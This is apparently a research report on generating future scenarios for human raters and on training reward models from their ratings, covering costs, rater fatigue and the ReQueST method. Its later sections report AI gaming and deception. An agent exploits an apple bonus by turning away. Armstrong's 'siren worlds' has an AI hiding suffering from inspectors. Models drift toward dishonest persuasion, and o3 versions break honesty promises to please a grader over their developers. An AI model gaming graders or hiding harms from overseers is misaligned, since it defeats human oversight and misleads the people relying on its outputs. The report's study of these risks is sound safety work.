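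Zhang and colleagues' method, Verbalized Sampling, asks a model for several answers in one response, each with a probability. A prompt might ask for five possible plots and their probabilities, sampled at random from the full range. It can also ask only for plots with a probability below 10 percent. In automatic tests on creative writing, the method raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. People also rated the diversity of pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

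| | One answer at a time | A list of answers | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

The gain for stories is modest, and *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that the method does about as well as asking for all the answers, or worse. On simple questions with up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8 percent of the possibilities when asked for all the answers and 87.2 percent when asked for answers with probabilities. Inventing plots is a different task from listing answers to simple questions, so the method may still be worth trying on outlines.

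Researchers should also be careful with the probabilities. When Zhang and colleagues asked for American states, the average probabilities closely matched how often each state's name occurs in a large collection of training text. At best, then, the method reproduces the distribution of what people have written. If half the stories about AI in the training data feature a rebellion, about half the stories in a faithful sample would too. Researchers can use the method to collect plots for outlines, remove those that contradict the premise sheet, and choose from the rest at random. They should still write each telling in a new conversation.

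Assigning the generator a persona, such as a poet known for startling images, has a less certain effect. Schaeffer and colleagues found that such instructions made metaphors much more varied by several embedding-based measures. The most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 34 percent of classifiable answers, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) cites a study in which expert prompting changed which conventions appeared in stories but did not reliably make the plots seem more diverse. Varying the nationality, as Rettberg and Wigers did with 236 of them, likewise changed the scenery more than the plot.

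Different source texts might change the generated futures more than a persona does. *Culture in the Code* points to Afrofuturism, which treats technology as a means of liberation from injustice, and to Indigenous futurism, which bases it on obligations across generations. Researchers could give the generator a short summary of one such tradition for each telling, to find consequences that the usual plots omit, such as what the city's residents owe to people who will live there in 2150. Nobody seems to have tested whether this approach makes ratings more accurate, and a model may reduce a tradition to its most familiar symbols.

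Human-written seeds have stronger support, because human plots are more varied. A person could write a paragraph describing the plot, and the generator could expand it. The paragraph should include the ending, because Li and colleagues found in *Narrative Flattening* that post-training made continuations more uniform even when the models were given between 40 and 90 percent of each human story. Researchers also have to make sure that people write the seeds themselves. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect metaphors from paid online workers, but gave up because they suspected that language models had written most of the metaphors.

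Asking a model for something different is a weak remedy for its habits. Thennal and Hatzel had several models take turns writing stories, showed each model all the earlier stories and told it to be as different as possible. The stories from any one model became less alike, but those from different models still resembled one another far more than they resembled human stories. Using several model families therefore helps mainly when combined with different seeds.

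### Unusual tellings and coherence

Increasing variety can reduce coherence. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites research in which higher temperature was only weakly associated with novelty and more strongly with incoherence. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, asking for several answers at once lowered quality somewhat, but less so for larger models. Schaeffer and colleagues' most effective instructions also raised the share of metaphors that the labeling model could not assign to a single idea, from 20 percent to between 39 and 45 percent.

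To select for rarity, Xu and colleagues built one story piece by piece, generating 100 candidates for each piece and keeping the most unusual. This took 2,000 times as many model calls as writing the story in one go, and on a finer measurement the result was still less distinctive than a human story from the same prompt. Selecting for rarity would also work badly in a rating study, because the rarest next event in Dorota's week is likely to be a disaster or a miracle.

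If researchers generate many versions of a story and let a model choose the best, they may lose the variety they generated. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* reviews evidence that model judges favor text they can easily predict. Xia and colleagues found that existing reward models tend to favor model-written stories over human ones. Given four stories, the best existing system they tested picked the one people preferred only 66.3 percent of the time.

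A safer method is to set a minimum standard and draw at random from the tellings that meet it. A telling should pass if a reader can follow it and it agrees with the premise sheet and the fact ledger, even if another telling has smoother prose. Researchers should also record which tellings are rejected. If half the tellings with an unsuccessful appeal are rejected but nearly all those with a successful one pass, the remaining set will again have too many happy endings. They should then repair or rewrite the rejected tellings without changing how they end.

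## Fitting the study to raters' attention and the budget

However well a telling passes these checks, people still have to read it, and their time limits how much a study can show them. Brysbaert (2024), in *How many words do we read per minute*, combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants. He estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute and fiction at 260. Most adults read fiction at between 200 and 320 words a minute, which gives these times:

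| Length of story | At 200 words a minute | At 260 | At 320 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 words | 2.5 minutes | 1.9 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| 3,500 words | 17.5 minutes | 13.5 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 20,000 words | 100 minutes | 77 minutes | 63 minutes |

The longest of these is about as long as Brysbaert's paper, which the British Psychological Society says takes about 80 minutes to read. Audiobook narrators speak at 140 to 180 words a minute, so narrating 20,000 words would take longer, about two hours.

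Older people and people reading in a second language are slower than average, so they earn less per hour from a fixed fee. If researchers set the fee for the longest story at $17.95, which is $14 an hour for an average reader, someone who needs 100 minutes earns $10.77 an hour. A strict time limit would be worse, because it would exclude slower readers from the sample.

Answering questions also takes time. Barnett and colleagues gave each rater three pairs of 300-word stories, or 1,800 words, which take about seven minutes to read. The median rater took about 14 minutes and spent most of the other seven on 24 ratings, at roughly 18 seconds each. When stories are this short, halving the number of questions saves about as much time as halving the text.

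### Fatigue and skimming

Half an hour of reading does not necessarily slow people down. Brysbaert describes a 1955 experiment in which students read short paragraphs and marked the word that spoiled each one. They read 317 words a minute for 30 minutes, about as fast as students typically read when the same test lasted less than two minutes. But the text was easy enough for a child of eleven or twelve. On a similar test with college-level text, students read only 154 words a minute in 1928 and 130 in 1978. Raters who have to notice details of an unfamiliar city may read at closer to these slower speeds. At 130 words a minute, 20,000 words take more than two and a half hours.

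People can also keep up their speed by paying less attention. The two professional writers who missed most of the planted errors in *Lost in Stories* probably did this. They took two days to read 200 stories. If those stories were as long as the benchmark's usual 8,000 to 10,000 words, reading them all once would take more than 100 hours. Even if the writers had split the stories evenly, each would have needed more than 48 hours.

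Rating simulated worlds can also be monotonous and cause motion sickness. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested the ReQueST method with paid contractors, one of whom spent eight hours scoring video clips. They describe the work as extremely monotonous. In one round of feedback, contractors also reported mild motion sickness because the interface lagged. The researchers recommend good pay, as many breaks as people need, and many contractors working briefly instead of a few working for hours. A rater who feels sick while walking through the 2075 city may also give it a lower rating.

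Researchers can measure fatigue in their own study by randomizing the order of the tellings and comparing the ratings that the same telling receives when it comes first and when it comes third. Barnett and colleagues tested only whether the order of the two stories in a pair mattered. They found no effect, but this doesn't show whether raters were as careful with the third pair as with the first.

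Researchers can also use the comparison to decide how many tellings to give each person. Suppose instructions take three minutes and each short telling takes five. A rater who judges one telling takes eight minutes, while a rater who judges three takes 18, or six minutes per telling. For the same total time, the longer sessions therefore produce a third more ratings. If fatigue raises the average error variance by more than a third, the shorter sessions are better. This calculation slightly favors long sessions because it treats ratings from the same person as independent, even though a strict rater will be strict about all three tellings.

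### Attention checks

Barnett and colleagues recruited 249 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. All had completed at least 100 tasks there and had an approval rating of at least 95 out of 100. The researchers then removed 15 people (6 percent) for failing at least two attention checks, which asked how much they agreed with nonsensical statements, such as a claim to live on sunlight like a plant.

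A check like this catches people who click through the questions without reading them, but not people who read the questions and only skim the story. To catch skimmers, researchers need questions about the scenario, such as how long Dorota has to wait for a hearing. These should come after the ratings, because asking them first would hint at what matters. One question with four possible answers lets through a quarter of the people who guess, but only one guesser in 64 would get three such questions right.

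Reading time gives another check. Brysbaert cites a review that found people can't read more than 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding, so nobody can properly read 3,500 words in under three and a half minutes. Even 500 words a minute is very fast, so it is worth checking the ratings of anyone who takes less than seven minutes.

Strict attention checks can bias the ratings. If researchers remove everyone who missed the six-week wait, they keep the raters most likely to have been upset by it. A fact that many careful raters miss may be badly placed in the text. Researchers can find this out in a pilot and move the fact. They should also set the exclusion rules before seeing any ratings, and report the results with and without the excluded raters.

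### Shortening the task

If the full account of the 2075 city has 20,000 words, a hundred raters would need a combined 128 hours or so to read it, so there is a strong case for giving them less.

The simplest remedy is a shorter scenario. A 500-word scenario takes two minutes to read, but it can cover perhaps three of the thirty consequences on the researchers' list. Ten versions with different consequences could cover all thirty, but a rater who read only one version wouldn't see how its consequences combine with those in the others. For example, a cut in care hours is harder on someone who also can't move closer to her family, and a rater who reads about only one of these problems will miss the added hardship.

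Following one resident instead of a dozen also gives raters much less to read. They can learn how common Dorota's trouble is from a single sentence, such as one saying that 1,500 decisions about care are wrong each year, though they may still give that figure less weight than her story.

Researchers could instead divide the account into segments and give each rater only one, but the scores may not add up to a judgment of the whole. In an experiment by Rahtz and colleagues, an agent's task was to eat apples, and contractors scored each moment of video by how close the agent was to the nearest apple. Each score was sensible, but an agent could have collected the most points by standing next to an apple without eating it, so the researchers had to add a bonus of 100 points for eating one.

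Dorota's week could go wrong in a similar way. Here are invented scores out of 10 from people who each read one day, beside the score from people who read all five:

| Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday | Friday | Average of the days | Whole week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 7 | 5.8 | 3 |

Someone who reads Wednesday without Tuesday sees a pleasant choir practice and doesn't know that Dorota is there with bad news she hasn't told anyone. Very small segments also don't save time. The contractors' clips lasted less than a second, and each took about 90 seconds to score by the researchers' estimate, or 51 seconds based on the total hours they report. At those rates, scoring one minute of video would take between one and two hours.

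A summary with the full text attached seems to avoid these problems, because raters can look up whatever they want. But the summary may leave out the one fact that would change their minds. Suppose it mentions that residents can appeal, but not that they wait six weeks with half their care. Raters who know about the wait give the city 3.5 and those who don't give it 6.5. If one rater in ten opens the full text and finds the wait, the average is still 6.2:

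0.9 × 6.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 6.2

Whoever writes the summary decides which facts matter, which is partly the raters' job. A better way is to have ten people read the full account first and say which facts affected their scores, and then require the summary to include those facts. Paying the ten people $14 an hour for their reading time, plus five minutes each for questions, costs about $191.

An AI guide that answers raters' questions gives them only the facts they think to ask about. Dorota's neighbors can't move away without giving up their homes, but a rater who assumes they can move freely will never ask. Raters who ask different questions will also learn different facts, so they will no longer be judging quite the same account. The guide's wording can sway them too, as model-written arguments did in *Arguments that Alter Minds*. It is safer to have the guide quote the fact ledger and say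 when the ledger doesn't cover a question. Researchers should keep a record of every question, and if many raters ask the same one, the researchers can add the answer to the scenario for everybody.

Most of the evidence that AI helps people with long texts comes from error-finding tasks. Automatic consistency checkers catch details that people miss, but they also miss some, especially in very long stories. Tests of these checkers don't show that people who use them reach the same judgment they would have reached by reading everything.

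A sensible test of any shortcut is to give a small group of raters the full account and compare their scores with those for the short version. If the short version averages 6.1 and the full one 4.0, the short version has left out something important.

### What generation costs

Providers of language models charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. In English, 20,000 words make about 27,000 tokens. *Gemini Developer API pricing* lists two of Google's strongest models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Neon, and Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing* adds a cheaper one, Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

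| Model | Per million tokens read | Per million tokens written | Writing 20,000 words once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $4.00 | $20.00 | $0.53 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $3.00 | $15.00 | $0.40 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | $1.50 | $7.50 | $0.20 |

The real cost is several times higher, because Google also charges for the tokens a model produces while thinking, and writing in stages takes many drafts and checks. But jobs that can wait cost half as much. Prices can also change during a study. Carbon's price doubled on December 1, 2026, when a promotion ended.

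An AI guide is affordable too. If a hundred raters each ask ten questions and Neon processes the full 20,000 words every time, the input costs about $80. Google charges a twentieth of the normal price for text stored from an earlier request, which could reduce this to about $4.

Video costs far more. Genie 4 generates 5,760 tokens for each second of video and sound, and 凤凰网 reports a price of $17.50 per million:

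5,760 × 60 × $17.50 / 1,000,000 = $6.05 a minute

Closing the web page doesn't immediately stop the charges. The researchers' software has to end the session explicitly, or a one-minute visit may run to the two-minute limit and cost twice as much. Google also limits how many people can explore at once. Of the three paid tiers, the lowest allows two active sessions and 50 requests a day, and the highest allows ten sessions and 1,000 requests a day.

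An ordinary video generator is cheaper for a scene that nobody needs to steer. Nangia's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026) announced a Google model that costs 30 percent less than its predecessor. At Genie 4's resolution, the model costs $0.07 a second, or about $4.20 a minute, according to ADSLZone's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash ya está disponible para todos* (2026). According to TrustList's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026), the lowest resolution costs about a third of that price and the highest about three times that price.

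The saving comes with extra work. *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that clips last three to 15 seconds, so a one-minute scene needs at least four. Researchers could use fewer by extending clips, up to the 30-second maximum that TrustList gives. The waiting room has to look the same in each clip. Google says the new model keeps people and places more consistent from shot to shot, and users can supply up to six reference images to help.

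### A budget for the 2075 city

Barnett and colleagues' study is a useful guide to the cost of raters. They paid 234 raters $3.25 each, a total of $760.50 before the platform's fees. That is $6.50 for each of the 117 pairs, slightly more than one minute of Genie 4 costs. Generating all the stories once would cost about $2 at Neon's current price.

That total excludes the researchers' own time. If the two who checked the original 150 pairs each read every story once at an average speed, they spent 11.5 hours between them. At an assumed $40 an hour, that would have cost $462, well over half of what the raters earned.

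The next table applies similar figures to the 2075 city, with five tellings and twenty raters for each. The amount of generation and checking is assumed:

- Raters earn $14 an hour and spend five minutes on instructions and questions. Those who explore a world get another minute to learn the controls.
- Neon writes and checks the text. Thinking, lists and drafts use ten times as many tokens as the finished story. Each long telling also takes 80 requests, because the model rereads the story so far for every scene and every check. This comes to $8 for a long telling and about 12 cents for a short one.
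- Researchers record four Genie 4 sessions per telling and keep the best. For the explored world, they run 20 trial sessions to measure drift, then one session per rater.
- Two people check each text at 130 words a minute, plus six minutes to compare it with the premise sheet. One person spends five minutes on each video. Checkers earn $40 an hour.

| | Short text | Long text | Recorded scene | Explored world |
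|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each rater gets | 500 words | 20,000 words | 500 words and a one-minute video | 500 words and one minute of exploring |
| Minutes per rater | 7 | 82 | 8 | 9 |
| Rater pay | $163 | $1,913 | $187 | $210 |
| Generation | $1 | $40 | $122 | $727 |
| Human checking | $67 | $1,067 | $133 | $467 |
| Total | $231 | $3,020 | $442 | $1,404 |

Nearly all the cost of either text is for people's time. A cheaper language model would save at most $40 on the long version, while a better model that halved the checking would save more than $500. Generation is the largest cost only for the explored world, where one minute of Genie 4 costs as much as 26 minutes of a rater's time.

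The recorded scene is much cheaper because all twenty raters share it. In general,

cost per telling = F + m × (w × t + g)

where F is the cost of whatever the raters share, m is the number of raters, w is their pay per minute and t is the minutes each one spends. The last term, g, is the cost of anything researchers have to generate and check for one rater alone. It is zero for a recording and about $9.38 for an explored world. With 200 raters per telling instead of 20, each rating of the recorded scene would fall from $4.42 to $2.12, but each rating of the explored world would fall only from $14.04 to $11.74.

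Recording several sessions is worth the money, because researchers can discard the faulty ones. As with written tellings, they should decide beforehand what counts as a fault.

A society of agents can cost more than any of these, even before rating begins. Simulating 1,000 agents for a week takes 672,000 actions. If each action requires Gemini 3.8 Flash to read 2,000 tokens and write 100, one run costs $1,260 at the introductory price that Google Cloud lists until the end of 2026, and twice that afterward. At the introductory price, ten runs would cost $12,600 with 1,000 agents or $1,260 with 100. The smaller society is a better place to start if the aim is only to find consequences for a written story.

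The long-text study costs as much as running the short-text study on thirteen premises. From the short texts, researchers would learn which futures people prefer on a first reading, but not whether they would keep those preferences after reading a fuller account. A reasonable compromise is to use short texts for every premise and add one long text, read by twenty raters, for each of the few premises where the decision matters most. Each long text would add about $604, of which only $8 is for generating it.

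## Training a reward model on rated futures

Even with a generous budget, researchers can collect human ratings for only a few dozen scenarios, while a system that plans ahead may have to compare thousands. A reward model has to predict the ratings people would give the rest, and its accuracy depends partly on which scenarios the researchers choose to show people.

### How ReQueST chooses its questions

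ReQueST, the algorithm that Reddy and colleagues proposed in 2019, looks for the cases whose labels would improve the reward model most. It works in a loop:

1. Train a model of trajectories on recordings of past behavior. The model can then produce new trajectories and estimate how probable each one is.
2. Synthesize a trajectory whose labels would be informative.
3. Ask a person to label each step of it as good, unsafe or neutral.
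4. Retrain the reward model on all the labels so far.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the person is satisfied with the reward model, and only then let an agent plan with it.

In step 2, the algorithm searches for the trajectory τ that maximizes

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

Here J(τ) measures how informative the trajectory is, p(τ) is its probability according to the model from step 1, and λ sets how much realism counts. Suppose a strange future has J = 3 and log p = −10, while a familiar one has J = 1 and log p = −2. The strange one wins if 3 − 10λ is greater than 1 − 2λ, which is true only when λ is below 0.25:

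| λ | Strange future | Familiar future | Which one the person labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | Strange |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.8 | Strange |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Either |
| 0.5 | −2 | 0 | Familiar |

Reddy and colleagues synthesize a separate trajectory for each of four versions of J. One favors trajectories unlike those already labeled. Another favors the lowest predicted reward, which produces examples of danger that ordinary recordings rarely contain. A third favors the highest predicted reward, to expose cases that the reward model overrates.

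The remaining version favors uncertainty. The researchers train several copies of the reward model from different random starting points and measure how far each copy's prediction p_i is from the average prediction p̄:

J = (1/m) Σ KL(p_i ‖ p̄)

Here, m is the number of copies, and KL measures the difference between two predictions, with zero meaning they are identical. Suppose four copies estimate the chance that raters would call a version of the 2075 city good. J is 0.37 if two copies estimate 90 percent and two estimate 10 percent, but zero if all four estimate 50 percent, although the average is the same. When the copies disagree, the existing ratings don't settle the question, so another rating would help. When they all estimate 50 percent, the raters themselves may be divided.

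Searching for trajectories with high predicted rewards exposed an error in the reward model for a simple navigation task, where an agent on a square map had to reach a goal and avoid a trap. In the demonstrations, the agent moved up and to the right until it reached the goal. The early reward model extrapolated from this and predicted even higher rewards beyond the goal, so the highest-scoring trajectories ended in the far corner. The simulated user labeled that corner neutral, which corrected the error before any agent had acted on it.

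For the final test, the agent started in the opposite corner, with the trap in its way. ReQueST's reward model recognized all the unsafe states, and its agent never entered the trap. The comparison agents failed 75 percent of the time because their reward models had learned only from trajectories that seldom went near the trap. But the researchers designed the task as a sanity check in which a λ of zero should perform best, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about other tasks.

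The best λ was different in other tasks. An intermediate value worked best for recognizing handwritten digits, while in a car-racing game it was best to require every clip to follow the learned simulator exactly. The racing agent faced the same kinds of track in training and testing, so strange clips were less useful, and they are also hard for a person to label. When the starting point in the navigation task did not change, ReQueST did no better than learning from ordinary trajectories. Synthesized cases are therefore most useful when a system will face unfamiliar situations, as any system planning for 2075 would.

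### Results with human raters

In the ReQueST test by Rahtz and colleagues, an agent had to eat three apples in a 3D arena without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 person-hours exploring the arena to provide recordings for the simulator, and rating the simulated clips took another 10.

The method caused between 3 and 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. All the method's falls during training were slips by contractors who were exploring. The finished agent ate two of the three apples on average. The standard agent ate all three, but it fell more than 900 times, even in the best case, before learning to avoid the edge.

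The agent's performance stopped improving after only about 250 ratings. One contractor did the rating in each round and mainly had to judge how close the nearest apple was, which people hardly disagree about. Learning what people think of a city where an AI system allocates care would probably take more ratings, because they may disagree strongly about it.

Rare events also caused problems. When Rahtz and colleagues replaced the detailed ratings with simple labels, the agent barely managed to eat one apple, because only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten. A reward model for the 2075 city could similarly learn almost nothing about failed appeals if only one account in fifty included a failed appeal.

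Choosing the best reward model was also difficult. A model's error on held-out ratings poorly predicted how well the agent performed with it, so the researchers chose settings by watching agents in the real arena. That method can't be used for a city that doesn't exist, because there is no real environment in which to watch the agents.

Work from 2026 makes the rating itself more efficient. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, replaced ReQueST's search with a person who drives around inside a learned simulator of the racing game, sometimes leaving the road on purpose. Raters then compare pairs of clips from those drives. These were the times needed to train the best version of each method:

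| | ReQueST | Driving in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Producing the clips | 242 minutes of computing | 5 minutes of driving |
| Giving feedback | 102 minutes | 66 minutes |

The person's clips were also more varied, though ReQueST found a few kinds of situation the person had missed. Asking people to invent strange futures may likewise be cheaper than an automated search, but they will leave out dangers they don't think of.

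In the same study, raters gave a reason when they rejected a clip as unsafe. The target probability of preferring a clip was 1 if it was the only safe one, and 0.75 if both were safe and the rater preferred it. In the usual formula for preferences, a probability of 0.75 corresponds to a score difference of about 1.1 (the natural logarithm of 3). No finite difference gives a probability of 1, so training keeps pushing the unsafe clip's score down. The resulting car left the road less often than cars trained on plain preferences, but it drove more cautiously and covered less new track.

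Raters of futures could mark catastrophes in the same way, separately from futures they merely dislike. Russell expects people to be able to recognize a catastrophe, but these labels have to be accurate. The method failed when Kazantzidis and colleagues corrupted more than 15 percent of the answers about unsafe clips. Corrupting 60 percent of the answers about pairs of safe clips did little damage, because the reasons given for the answers limited it.

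### Keeping realism separate from goodness

Recent studies have also collected preferences about whether a simulated world is realistic. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes a maze whose simulator mistakenly lets an agent pass through a wall. Someone asked which of two attempts is better may choose the one that goes through the wall because it reaches the exit sooner, and that answer rewards the simulator's mistake. If asked which attempt is more realistic, the same person will probably choose the one that goes around.

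Bhamidipaty and colleagues use the realism answers to repair the simulator. In their formula, the probability that a person finds A more realistic than B depends on how likely the simulator considers each one:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(log p(A) − log p(B))))

Training adjusts p so that the simulator assigns less probability to walking through walls. Training on 1,600 comparisons, concentrated where the simulator was least certain, raised its accuracy in a ten-by-ten maze from 87.6 to 97.2 percent. However, a program supplied the answers, and training a simulator from scratch took about a million comparisons. The method looks better suited to fixing a few mistakes than to teaching a simulator how a society works.

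The 2075 city could have the same problem as the maze. Suppose Dorota's father gets his care back after the required six-week wait in one telling and overnight in another. Raters will prefer the overnight ending, and the reward model may learn to favor futures that break the city's rules. Researchers should therefore ask raters about realism separately and remove impossible tellings before training on the ratings of how good each future is.

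Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldReward*, collected human judgments of 760 pairs of videos from several world models. Three people compared each pair on how well the camera followed its commands, on appearance and on motion. A reward model trained to predict such judgments agreed with them 78 percent of the time on camera control, 81 percent on appearance and 73 percent on motion. The study shows only that a model can learn to predict judgments of video quality, because raters were not asked whether the world in the video would be good to live in.

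Its way of handling long videos needs changing for rated futures. Brief faults are easy to miss in a whole video, so the reward model judges short segments and takes a majority vote. Rating Dorota's week one day at a time would have the same weakness. A version that was slightly nicer from Monday to Saturday would win by six votes to one even if her father died for lack of care on Sunday. Kazantzidis and colleagues have a better rule for such cases: the most serious reason for rejecting a clip decides its label.

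A reward model also has to learn which part of a future caused the preference. *PRIMT* (2025) describes a system in which a language model identifies the steps that made one trajectory preferable and writes variants that change those steps and little else. Differences in preference can then help the reward model attribute credit to those steps. Matched pairs of scenarios would also help, for example two versions that differ only in the length of the wait for an appeal. However, *PRIMT* uses judgments from models, so people would have to confirm that such changes affect their ratings of futures.

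### From driving games to whole societies

To use ReQueST's objective on written futures, researchers would need an estimate of p. A language model can provide one by adding up its log probabilities for the words:

log p(text) = Σ log p(word given the earlier words)

Nobody seems to have tested this objective on stories, so the problems below are inferences from the formula. Longer texts score lower because they have more words. If the average word has a log probability of −3, a 400-word story scores −1,200 and a 500-word story scores −1,500. With λ at 0.1, the longer story loses 30 more points than the shorter one, far more than the differences in J in the earlier example. Dividing the log probability by the number of words would fix this.

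A larger problem would remain, because a language model gives high probability to familiar prose as well as to likely events. "The panel apologized and restored his hours" may score higher than "the panel had mislaid his file and adjourned", even if real panels adjourn far more often than they apologize. Raising λ to make the futures more realistic could bring back the generator's stock plots, while lowering it could let in nonsense.

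Researchers can avoid much of this by estimating p for the events alone, without the prose. They could generate 200 one-page outlines and ask experts or a forecasting system how plausibly each chain of events follows from the premise. Several copies of the reward model would then score the outlines, and the generator would write full scenarios only for the plausible outlines that the copies disagree about or score unusually high or low. At Neon's current price, writing the outlines once costs about $2. The plausibility estimates would be rough, but they wouldn't depend on style.

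Reward models can also mistake surface features for what people care about. In the racing game, the car still drove well when Kazantzidis and colleagues changed the color of either the road or the grass. When they changed both, its performance fell sharply, probably because the reward model had learned to associate gray with safety and green with danger. A model trained on stories about the 2075 city might similarly associate choirs with a good future and waiting rooms with a bad one. Researchers could test this by writing a story with a full choir and a cruel care system and checking whether the predicted rating is too high.

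People in a society want different things. If half the raters give a future 9 out of 10 and half give it 1, the average is the same as if everyone had given it 5. A reward model that predicts only the average can't distinguish these cases. Researchers should train the model to predict the full distribution of ratings. Someone still has to decide what a planning system should do when raters are divided.

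### Futures that only look good

The searches described so far look for informative cases. A planning system would instead search for futures with high scores, and some of those scores would be mistaken. Rahtz and colleagues saw this with a bonus they had added for eating apples, which the agent received when a nearby apple disappeared. Sometimes the agent walked up to an apple and turned sharply away, so that the apple vanished from view and the agent got the bonus without eating the apple. It could then turn back and collect the bonus again.

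With small, ordinary errors, searching for high ratings still helps. Suppose a future's predicted rating is its true value plus an error, and both follow bell curves centered on zero. The expected true value of a future with predicted rating s is then

s × σ_v² / (σ_v² + σ_e²)

where σ_v² is the variance of the true values and σ_e² is the variance of the errors. If the two variances are equal, half of the winner's apparent advantage is error, but the winner is still the best choice. The danger comes from rare futures with enormous errors, which look wonderful and are terrible.

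In 2014 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong called such futures "siren worlds". In his thought experiment, an AI with bad intentions can only propose future worlds, and people inspect each one before deciding whether to bring it about. The AI would design a world that passes every inspection and hide suffering where nobody looks. A world is far more complicated than any list of checks, so the AI would have many places to hide it.

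Armstrong then argues that siren worlds are a risk even if no AI designs them, because a wide enough search through possible worlds for the best-looking one could select a siren world. Even without any hidden horror, the search would favor what he calls "marketing worlds", which look excellent but may be bad in every other way. Adding another check doesn't solve the problem, because the search then favors worlds that pass that check too.

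One objection is that good worlds should be easier to find, since they need no machinery to hide anything. Armstrong replies by imagining two rulers competing for an outside inspector's approval. One rules over people who are happy and free, and the other over puppets who display whatever the inspector wants to see. The puppets will score higher. So even if good worlds are far more common, the highest-rated worlds could still be fake.

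The argument doesn't show how often siren worlds would occur, and it assumes a very wide search. But a written future is easier to fake than a whole world, because raters see only a few pages and the generator can leave things out. A generator optimized for ratings might set every story in a district where the AI system works well, and no rater would learn about the district where it doesn't.

There is some evidence that optimizing text for approval makes it less honest. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models on the sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts that a simulated audience preferred. They counted five kinds of harmful content, such as disinformation, for each model and found increases in nine of the ten cases. The share of one model's sales pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28 to 2.60 percent. When real people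 compared that model's pitches from before and after training, they preferred the later ones 56.2 percent of the time.

Most of the pitches remained accurate, and one model's social media posts contained less disinformation after training. Still, El and Zou had instructed the models to be truthful and had not directly rewarded falsehoods. A generator trained on ratings could drift in the same way toward futures that appeal to raters and leave out the drawbacks.

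A capable model might also learn to work out what the grader wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. They trained copies on invented documents about what the grader rewards, then gave them a coding task that could be completed only by breaking a promise to be honest:

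| Version of o3 | Broken promises if the grader rewards completing the task | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The documents also stated that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of whatever the grader rewarded, so the late version mostly followed the grader rather than its developers. Højmark and colleagues explain that more varied training may not prevent this, because a model that correctly predicts the grader's preferences scores as high as one with the intended goal, and the scores don't distinguish the two. These were coding tasks, but a generator that had learned to predict raters would also score well, whether or not its futures were good.

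### Safeguards and their limits

The simplest precaution is not to train the generator on the ratings, include them in its prompts or use them to choose between versions of a story. This is hard to do completely, because even trying ten prompts and keeping the one whose stories rate highest optimizes the stories for approval. Commercial models have also already been trained on human preferences, which may be one reason their stories end tidily. The precaution also protects only the ratings, because a planning system that uses the finished reward model will still search for whatever scores highest.

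Limiting that search reduces the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one candidate future in 1,000 is excellent and one in 100,000 is a siren world that scores even higher:

| Futures searched | Chance of finding an excellent one | Chance of finding a siren world |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

A system that always picks the top-scoring future should search only a few thousand. Armstrong also suggests accepting any future that is good enough. If only good futures and siren worlds pass the test and the system picks one at random, it has about a 1 percent chance of picking a siren world, however many futures it searches. Another suggestion is to compare only the outcomes of real decisions. Twenty-five yes-or-no choices lead to about 33.6 million futures, and he thinks a siren world is unlikely to be among so few, provided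 that none of the choices puts an approval-seeking AI in charge.

All of this depends on siren worlds being much rarer than good ones, and nobody knows whether they are. If they were equally common, no search would be safe, however small, because even a random pick would be a siren world half the time.

A second model could look for what a scenario omits. *WorldReward* gives some idea of how well such checks work. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the training labels and explanations, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 checked them and changed something in 42 percent. People confirmed 87 percent of the changes they reviewed, although two-thirds of the changes affected only the explanation. Wang and colleagues sent only the changed labels to people, so an error that both models missed would have stayed in the data.

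Two models may well miss the same things. If each overlooks 30 percent of serious omissions and their mistakes are unrelated, 9 percent will escape both. If they have the same blind spots, the share that escapes both could be close to 30 percent. Researchers can test the auditor as they do with planted contradictions, by deleting known consequences from spare scenarios and counting how many of the deletions it notices. They should also keep the auditor's reports out of the generator's training, because the generator may otherwise learn to write scenarios that satisfy the auditor.

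ReQueST suggests a more direct test, in which people rate the futures that the reward model scores highest before any system acts on the scores. In the navigation task, this helped keep the reward model from mistaking neutral or unsafe states for good ones, and such mistakes were rare. Rahtz and colleagues did a similar test in their second round of ratings, when contractors rated 100 clips with very high predicted rewards and 100 with very low ones. For the 2075 city, people might find that the top-scoring futures all include full choirs but no information about who receives care.

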